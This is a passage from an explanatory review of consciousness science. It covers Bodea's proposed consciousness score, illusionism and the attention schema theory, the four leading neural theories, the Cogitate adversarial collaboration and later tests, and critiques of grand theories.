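Some researchers combine this idea with emergence. *Steps forward to synthetic consciousness measurement* (Bodea, 2026) defines consciousness as an "emergent, dynamic capacity" that lets a system "internally model its own states" and its interactions with its surroundings. The definition also requires integrated processing that refers to the system itself, intentional adaptation, and "the contextual attribution of significance to experience".

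Bodea means weak emergence, which nearly every neuroscientist already accepts, so the word "emergent" adds little. "Model its own states" is more informative, but a phone that displays its remaining battery charge also represents one of its own states. The other conditions therefore have to exclude the phone, and one of them uses the word "experience", which makes the definition circular if it means felt experience and doesn't exclude much if it means any input the system receives.

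According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the literature, Graziano and his colleague Sabine Kastner held that consciousness is information that the brain computes, not an emergent property. They could still call attention emergent, since it arises from the interactions of many neurons. But on their view awareness doesn't arise from attention in that way. The brain has to construct it, as someone has to draw a map of a coastline.

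Bodea also proposes a consciousness score that multiplies ratings for intelligence, senses, parallel processing, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and data processing. An adult scores 539, a child aged two to four scores 117.5 and a dog scores 13.6. Bodea sets the threshold for consciousness at 100, by convention, and gives the older AI model GPT-4 a score of 95.1.

The self-modelling part of the score depends on how many layers of metacognition a system has. Bodea assigns five to people and three to GPT-4, but these counts are a matter of judgement. With one more layer, GPT-4 would score about 110 and count as conscious.

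Bodea says that the score measures access and isn't meant to detect felt experience. The paper also describes the threshold, the score and the different levels of consciousness as perspectives on one "latent construct", or hidden variable. It therefore uses both senses of "modelled", because the system models itself and the scientist infers how conscious it is. That inference needs its own evidence. A score made by multiplying five ratings would be justified, as C was, by correctly predicting something not used to make the ratings.

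### Why should a model seem like anything?

Frankish calls the main difficulty for his view the illusion problem, which is to explain why felt qualities seem so strongly to exist if they don't. A stick in water looks bent, and that look is an experience. If every illusion is an experience, then an illusion of experience makes no sense, because anyone who had it would be having an experience.

Illusionists answer that a system can misrepresent something without having an experience of it. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" misrepresents the tank without experiencing anything. They take "it seems to me that I have a felt pain" to describe a strong tendency to judge that one has a felt pain. Graziano similarly denies that people become conscious of the attention schema, since that consciousness would itself need explaining. On his account, information from the schema reaches the systems for thought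 and speech, which then form the belief that one has subjective awareness. He says in *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness* that his explanation stops where "the machine claims that it has subjective awareness", and that explaining a claim is a matter of engineering.

This answer is coherent, but it has to explain why the belief takes such a strange form. The body schema also leaves out mechanisms, yet people don't conclude that their arms are made of something non-physical. A model that omits the neurons could have given people no opinion about what awareness is made of. Graziano and Webb partly answer this by pointing out that attention has no colour, sharp edge or exact location, so a model of it would depict something vague and invisible. People can also correct their idea of an arm by looking at it, but they can't look at their own attention.

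Someone with a toothache may accept all this as an account of why she says her tooth hurts, and still think it leaves out the hurting. An illusionist has to reply that the model would make her think so whether or not it was true. If the theory is right, her certainty isn't evidence against it. But most people are surer of a toothache than they could be of any theory in neuroscience, and this isn't obviously unreasonable.

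The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that illusionists replace one hard problem with an equally hard one. If the illusion involves experience, the original problem remains. If it consists only of beliefs, illusionists have to explain why these beliefs survive everything people learn about the brain, when other false beliefs usually weaken.

The best reply is that a stubborn belief is the kind of thing scientists know how to explain. People still see a stick in water as bent after they learn about refraction, because the visual system isn't corrected by what they know, and an automatic model of attention could be equally stubborn. Chalmers calls the question of why people think there is a hard problem the "meta-problem", and he counts it among the easy problems because it concerns what people say and judge. Graziano (2019) aims his theory directly at it in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*.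 So if explaining the beliefs is enough, Prinz seems to be wrong that the new problem is as hard as the original. Chalmers would say that it isn't enough, and that somebody could solve the meta-problem completely and still not know why pain hurts.

### Does the word keep changing its meaning?

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, who thinks experience is fundamental, accuses Graziano of changing what he means by "consciousness" when it suits him. In IAI News' *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness*, his half of an exchange with Graziano, Kastrup quotes Graziano's statement that "consciousness doesn't happen. It's a mistaken construct" and his later complaint that critics wrongly accuse him of saying consciousness doesn't exist. Kastrup thinks Graziano must deny felt experience to claim he has avoided the hard problem, but then uses "consciousness" to mean something else when critics point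 out that pinpricks hurt.

Graziano (2020) replies in *Consciousness and the attention schema* by separating what the brain has, what its models represent, and what a person believes as a result. The brain has attention, which is real. Its model of attention, the attention schema, represents attention as an intangible presence, which is not real. The person believes in this presence, and that belief is real. A sentence that denies consciousness can therefore be true of the presence and false of attention.

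But Kastrup has a point about the word "consciousness". Graziano and Webb wrote in 2015 that awareness is the brain's model of attention. In 2020 Wilterson and colleagues, including Graziano, said that a person is conscious of something when she attends to it and her attention schema represents that attention. By 2024 Graziano thought it a mistake to ask which part of the system was the consciousness, like looking for the part of a car that contains its "drive-around essence". These may all describe one theory, but each gives a different account of what "consciousness" refers to.

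Graziano could replace the word "consciousness" with "attention", "the attention schema" and "the claim to be aware", and his predictions about rings and rules would be the same. Kastrup could accept all the experimental results and still disagree with him about whether a pinprick has the felt quality that people believe it has.

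## Have theories of consciousness supplied a mechanism?

Graziano set out to explain why people claim to be aware. Most other theorists want to explain what makes a person conscious at all, and conscious of one thing rather than another. In 2022 Bayne and Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, as Bayne recalls in PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Four theories have attracted most of the attention. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, published in 2025 by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, a supporter of each explains what the theory is about, how it is supposed to work and what would count against it.

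### Four proposals

Dehaene, who defends global neuronal workspace theory, takes consciousness to be a way of processing information. Specialised circuits process faces, colours and words unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it activates a network of nerve cells whose long fibres link the front of the brain with distant regions. The network amplifies the information and makes it available to other systems, including those for speech and planning. Dehaene calls this ignition because activity rises suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a picture appears. The network handles one piece of information at a time, so anything else has to wait. He says it would count against the theory if people could experience two incompatible things at the same moment.

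An experiment on macaques supports him. Researchers showed the monkeys a dot so faint that they reported it only some of the time. Cells in the visual cortex responded strongly whether or not a monkey reported the dot. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired in a burst when a monkey reported a dot, even if none was there. But a monkey that reports a dot has also made a decision, and the burst might reflect the decision.

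Lamme suspects that much frontal activity has to do with reporting. In his recurrent processing theory, consciousness is the experience itself, which someone can have without being able to report it. Signals from the eye first sweep forward through the visual areas, which pick out edges, colours and faces within about a tenth of a second. Lamme thinks this sweep is always unconscious. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and the exchange combines the features into a single scene. He thinks this local feedback is enough for experience, and that the frontal regions are needed only for attending, remembering and reporting. Finding either the feedback or the experience without the other would count against his theory.

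His evidence includes an illusion in which people see an undrawn triangle because three notched discs suggest its corners. Masking the picture removed the brain's response to the illusory triangle, while distracting the volunteers did not. This suggests that the brain can assemble a triangle without attention, but it doesn't show that the distracted volunteers experienced one.

Higher-order theorists think a perception becomes conscious only when the brain also represents, in some way, that it has that perception. The brain's representation of an apple could guide a hand to it without any experience, much as D.B. could reach for targets he said he couldn't see. Supporters disagree about how much the further representation contains. Fleming thinks it may do little more than track whether the signal for the apple is reliable or just noise. Others think it determines the whole experience, so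 a person could experience something her visual system isn't registering.

In one test of his version, Fleming's group gave volunteers cues such as "you will probably see nothing, but if you do see something, it will be a face". Responses to surprises about what the picture showed appeared in visual areas, while responses to surprises about whether there was a picture appeared further forward, in the medial prefrontal cortex. The volunteers didn't have to respond, so reporting can't explain the difference. But a brain might register unconsciously that something unexpected has appeared. Fleming says he would have to reformulate the theory if researchers disabled the higher-order representation and people still claimed to be aware. He thinks the representation belongs to a network and not to one region, so nobody knows what to disable.

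Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience instead of the brain. Its supporters list five properties that they think every experience must have: it exists for the person who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They conclude that a physical system with matching properties must have parts that affect one another in a way that separate parts could not reproduce. If two lamps each copy what the other was doing a second ago, cutting the wire between them removes all the pair's power to determine its own future. If each lamp had copied only itself, the cut would change nothing. A number called Φ (phi) measures how much of this power a system would lose if it were divided, and the theory equates an experience with the system's whole structure of causes and effects.

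Supporters use the theory to explain why the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's nerve cells, seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. Its circuits work in separate modules, whereas cells towards the back of the cortex form densely connected grids. They explain dreamless sleep similarly, since the cells stay active but no longer influence one another the way they do in waking life. Melanie Boly, who presented the theory in the exchange, said it would be in serious trouble if Φ turned out to be higher during a major epileptic seizure, when people lose consciousness, or higher among molecules than among nerve cells.

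### Did the viewers see the gorilla?

All the theorists said they wanted to explain what experience is like, and treated reports only as evidence about it. But they could not agree on which states are experiences, for example in inattentional blindness, as when people counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. Experiments on the theories have also focused on different things, according to a database of 503 experiments.

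| Theory | Was the unnoticed gorilla conscious? | What most experiments have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No, because attention was elsewhere | Particular contents (72 per cent) |
| Higher-order | No, because the brain did not represent its own perception | Particular contents (71 per cent) |
| Recurrent processing | Yes, although the viewer cannot report it | Particular contents (97 per cent) |
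| Integrated information | Perhaps some shapes and colours, but not a gorilla as such | Whole states, such as sleep (81 per cent) |

Lamme admits his answer is hard to believe. He argues that physicists accepted strange claims in quantum physics when the evidence was good enough, and that consciousness researchers should be equally willing to overrule intuition. Fleming replies that a sufficiently strange claim about consciousness may no longer be about what researchers set out to explain.

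Lamme does have some evidence from experiments in which people see an array of objects and then a second array with one object changed. They usually miss the change, but if a cue between the two arrays points to the right place, they can say what was there. The first array must have left a detailed trace, and Lamme thinks people saw the whole array and forgot most of it. Dehaene can reply that the trace was unconscious until the cue drew attention to it. Quantum physicists could win over doubters with measurements that both sides trusted, but nobody has such a measurement for consciousness. Lamme himself said that the argument had become almost a matter of taste.

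According to *Illuminating consciousness* (2026), integrated information theorists concentrate on why a physical system should have experience at all, while workspace theory is primarily about access. The local feedback and workspace proposals might therefore be partly compatible, since local feedback could put together the illusory triangle and the workspace could then make it available for speech. Lamme and Dehaene would still disagree about which step brings about the experience.

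How far theories of consciousness have supplied a mechanism depends on what the mechanism is meant to explain. Workspace theorists probably come closest. Their mechanism explains how information becomes available, and they have named its parts and activities and simulated them on computers. But nobody has specified how many cells must take part, in which layers of the cortex, or for how long. Recurrent processing theorists have a good account of how the brain combines features, but the spinal cord also contains feedback, and Lamme accepts that he has to say which kind of feedback matters. Integrated information theorists hold that the structure of causes and effects is the experience, rather than a process that produces it, so their theory could be true and still supply no mechanism in the usual sense.

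Dehaene said that none of these accounts, including his own, deserved to be called a theory yet, and suggested "framework" or "hypothesis" instead. He is right by the standard of the kinetic theory of gases, which predicts how fast helium will leak through a hole.

### The Cogitate experiment

In 2018 supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory began planning an experiment that could count against either theory. They modelled it on observations of the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted a shift of about 1.75 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge and Newton's about half that, so the same photographs could favour one over the other. In an adversarial collaboration like this one, rivals agree on the experiment and write down their predictions before anyone collects the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol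 for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the project, called Cogitate.

Volunteers looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for half a second, one second or a second and a half. In each short block they watched for two pictures, such as one face and one object. The other faces and objects in the block belonged to categories that mattered for the task, while the letters and symbols didn't. Other blocks reversed this. The researchers could therefore separate the brain activity that goes with seeing a picture from the activity that goes with looking for one.

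The rivals disagreed about three things:

- **Content.** A computer program would learn to tell faces from objects using brain activity recorded when those categories mattered, and then try to do so when they didn't. Workspace theorists expected this to work with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theorists expected the best results from the back of the brain.
- **Timing.** Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another after it vanished, with little in between, because the workspace has to update only when something changes. Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the experience.
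- **Synchrony.** When someone saw a face, workspace theorists expected the brain's face area to synchronise with the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theorists expected it to synchronise with early visual areas.

The table gives the predictions about timing, in seconds after the picture appeared.

| Picture lasts | Workspace theory: bursts at the front | Integrated information theory: activity at the back |
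|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5, then 0.8 to 1.0 | Until about 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5, then 1.3 to 1.5 | Until about 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.5, then 1.8 to 2.0 | Until about 1.5 |

Teams with no commitment to either theory tested 256 people. They used functional MRI to track blood flow in some participants' brains and sensors to measure the magnetic fields of others' brains. The third group were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The teams planned to develop the analysis on half the data and then check it on the other half.

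The experiment had no separate test of consciousness. Melloni and colleagues assumed that people would experience each picture for as long as it was on the screen, since it was large, clear and in the centre of their view, and they tracked the volunteers' eyes to check where they were looking. This was a sensible way to avoid cases like the gorilla, because supporters of every theory accept that people consciously see such pictures. But a visible face also sets off plenty of unconscious processing, and recordings of visible pictures alone can't separate this from conscious processing. The plan therefore included a second experiment, in which distraction would stop people seeing some of the pictures.

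The Cogitate Consortium's results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, partly supported both theories. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the pictures, and the prefrontal cortex carried information about the category a person was seeing. But the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some plainly visible details, and the burst after a picture vanished was largely missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that weak instruments can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theorists had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, and this was missing too. Oscar Ferrante, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that "both theories are incomplete".

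Each side emphasised the results that suited it. Supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Under the protocol, their theory predicted a second burst only if the person consciously noticed that the picture had gone, so they could argue that the volunteers' thoughts had already moved on. Integrated information theorists could point to the lasting activity at the back of the brain. They could also argue that the experiment had tested only their ideas about where in the brain to look, since nobody had measured Φ.

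Such replies can be legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists may reasonably protect a theory's central idea by changing the assumptions around it, provided that the changes lead to successful new predictions. The consortium took a similar view and declined to name a winner. Workspace theorists could meet Lakatos's standard by correctly predicting, for instance, that the second burst will appear whenever people have to watch for the moment a picture disappears. That prediction is a little too easy, though, because the task itself would make people attend to the disappearance.

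### Other tests

Cogitate is one of five such projects that the Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded. It was still the only one with published results in September 2025, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. Another project, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares the three in detail.

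One of the INTREPID theories, based on active inference, holds that the contents of a person's consciousness change only when she actively samples the world, by moving her eyes or shifting her attention. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a moving pattern, which can make a stationary spot at the edge of vision seem to vanish. In one condition, people look towards the place where the spot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the experimenters move the whole display, so that the image on the retina shifts as it would have if the eyes had moved. If the theory is right, the spot should reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The researchers were still collecting data in December 2025.

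Supporters of the other two theories expect either the same result or no difference, but with less confidence. The researchers will therefore weight each prediction by how sure its supporters were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that active inference theorists are 90 per cent sure that the spot will reappear sooner and integrated information theorists are 60 per cent sure. If the spot does reappear sooner, the odds shift towards active inference by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If it doesn't, they shift the other way by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4. A theory therefore loses more support when a confident prediction fails than it gains when one succeeds. Robinson and colleagues advise against judging any theory until all the results are in, because each experiment mainly tests a single theory.

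Another experiment concerns the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light-sensitive cells. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) tests whether differences in the brain's wiring distort the experience of space even where the cells are inactive. Integrated information theory predicts this effect because it holds that inactive cells can contribute to experience as long as they could affect others. Most other theorists would find the effect surprising, which makes it a good test. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice. They can record from the animals' brains in more detail than is usually possible in people, but the animals can't describe what they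 see.

### Is integrated information theory pseudoscience?

The Cogitate researchers first presented their results in June 2023, at the conference where Koch conceded his bet with Chalmers. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. According to Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?*, they argued that nobody could test its core claims with current technology. Critics also objected that the theory implies too many things are conscious. Even the two lamps that copy each other would have a trace of experience. Aaronson had pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

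The complaint about testing is partly right. To calculate Φ exactly, researchers need to know what a system does next from each of its possible states. Twenty cells that are either on or off have about a million states. Treated the same way, the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* have about 8 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Boly replied that researchers can calculate Φ exactly for small systems and approximate it for larger ones. She also described the perturbational complexity index, which uses a magnetic pulse, as a crude stand-in for Φ. But the index also fits other theories, including Dehaene's, so a good result with it doesn't favour Tononi's.

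"Pseudoscience" still seems the wrong word for integrated information theory. Its proponents agreed in advance to a prediction about synchrony, and it failed in public. Their claim that experience *is* a structure of causes and effects has not been tested directly, but neither has the claim that experience is what happens when the brain broadcasts information. In an April 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, Seth and Alex Gómez-Marín defended the theorists' right to be wrong and argued that consciousness researchers may even have a duty to be bold.

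### Have the grand theories earned their keep?

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think the trouble goes well beyond one theory. Their October 2026 article in *Neuron* asks whether grand theories of consciousness have earned their keep, and answers that they haven't. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their working title was much ruder. Their argument has three main parts:

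1. "Consciousness" has no agreed definition, so a theory of it has a broad, fuzzy target and can hardly miss.
2. Supporters can absorb almost any result by treating a failed prediction as an "implementation problem" or by quietly changing what their terms mean. Neither side gave up its theory after Cogitate.
3. The field's real advances have come from careful experiments that no grand theory suggested.

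Goodale and Owen illustrate the third point with Owen's own brain scans of unresponsive patients as they imagined playing tennis. His team began with a practical question, whether a scan could detect awareness that bedside tests miss, and the answer changed how doctors think about such patients. Goodale and Owen add that physics also began with observations of falling bodies and electrical currents, long before anyone had a grand theory.

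The history of temperature measurement supports Goodale and Owen, since people built good thermometers long before they had a theory of heat. But the complexity index is an awkward case for their third point, because Casali and colleagues based it on ideas behind integrated information theory. A theory can suggest a valuable measurement even if the theory is wrong. Goodale and Owen could accept this, since they object only to theory that runs too far ahead of the evidence.

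Seth defends the Cogitate project on the grounds that it forced vague theories to become more precise, and he seems to be right. Without the two theories, few people would have thought to check whether the prefrontal cortex reacts when a picture vanishes. The expected burst of activity did not appear, and any account of consciousness now has to fit that result. Fleming considers the number of theories a sign that people can turn their ideas into testable models. Mudrik and colleagues warn that refuting young theories too early could stop them from developing.

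*Methodological issues in consciousness research* questions whether adversarial collaborations can much reduce the number of competing theories, since each takes years and covers only a few of them. Two dozen theories would make 276 pairs to compare. Supporters will also revise their theories in the meantime, so a project may refute a version that nobody still holds.

### The stream, and shared parts

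In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, blame most theorists' assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They compare experience instead to ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

If they are right, the Cogitate results are harder to interpret than they seemed. Someone who stares at an irrelevant letter for a second and a half may be conscious of it only at the start. The lack of lasting synchrony would then not be evidence against integrated information theory, because there was no lasting experience for it to match. But the lasting activity at the back of the brain would no longer support the theory either, because it continued after the experience ended. The results would be less of a problem for workspace theory, because people who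 had stopped being conscious of the letter would have nothing to update when it vanished. To check, researchers would have to find out when awareness of the letter lapsed, which raises the same difficulty as Block's unnoticed drill.

Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard (2023), in *A construct-first approach to consciousness science*, suggest that researchers stop comparing whole theories and study the ideas they have in common. They take the central term of each theory, such as "workspace", and ask what it amounts to in nerve cells. For three of the four theories, much of the answer is how strong a signal is, how long it stays stable, and how far feedback spreads. Lamme thinks moderate amounts are enough for experience, while Dehaene thinks it takes a good deal more. Cleeremans's higher-order theory also requires strength and stability, along with a further network that redescribes the signal.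 He adds an upper limit, beyond which awareness fades again, as it may when a skill becomes automatic. Integrated information theory fits less well, because it requires feedback but no activity.

Fazekas and colleagues' approach turns a dispute between theories into a variable that can be manipulated. Researchers might hold the strength of a signal constant, gradually let feedback spread further, and look for the point at which people become conscious. That point is hard to recognise because Lamme would expect experience to begin well before people could report it, whereas Dehaene would wait for something like a report. The approach makes it much clearer what Lamme and Dehaene disagree about, but it doesn't provide a sign of consciousness that both would accept.

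### Definitions or data?

Fallon and Pitts note that some people blame the field's difficulties on shifting definitions and others on imprecise measurements of the brain. Many gaps are due to missing data. Nobody knows which layers of the cortex take part in ignition, or whether denser recordings would reveal the synchrony that Cogitate failed to find. Mudrik and colleagues complain that most experiments use simple pictures that are far from everyday experience.

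But more data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether viewers consciously saw the gorilla. A perfect recording of every nerve cell in a viewer's head would show feedback in the visual areas and no broadcast, and each theorist would give the same answer as before. Mudrik and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that the theory an experiment will support can be predicted from its design alone. Many researchers have apparently been building their idea of consciousness into their methods. Disagreement about what counts as a conscious state is therefore the larger obstacle to choosing between the theories.

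Mudrik and colleagues suggest that experts might agree on a definition through several rounds of structured voting. That would help people understand one another, but it wouldn't be evidence, since most chemists in 1770 would have voted for phlogiston. Another option is to use a successful theory to decide the hard cases, as chemists did when their account of water led them to include frost and exclude alcohol. Lamme hopes for something like this when he says that people who find his theory's explanations powerful should accept its surprising conclusion about unnoticed stimuli. But the chemists' account had first succeeded with liquids that everyone already agreed were water. The equivalent for Lamme or Dehaene would be a run of precise, correct predictions about pictures that everyone agrees people can see.
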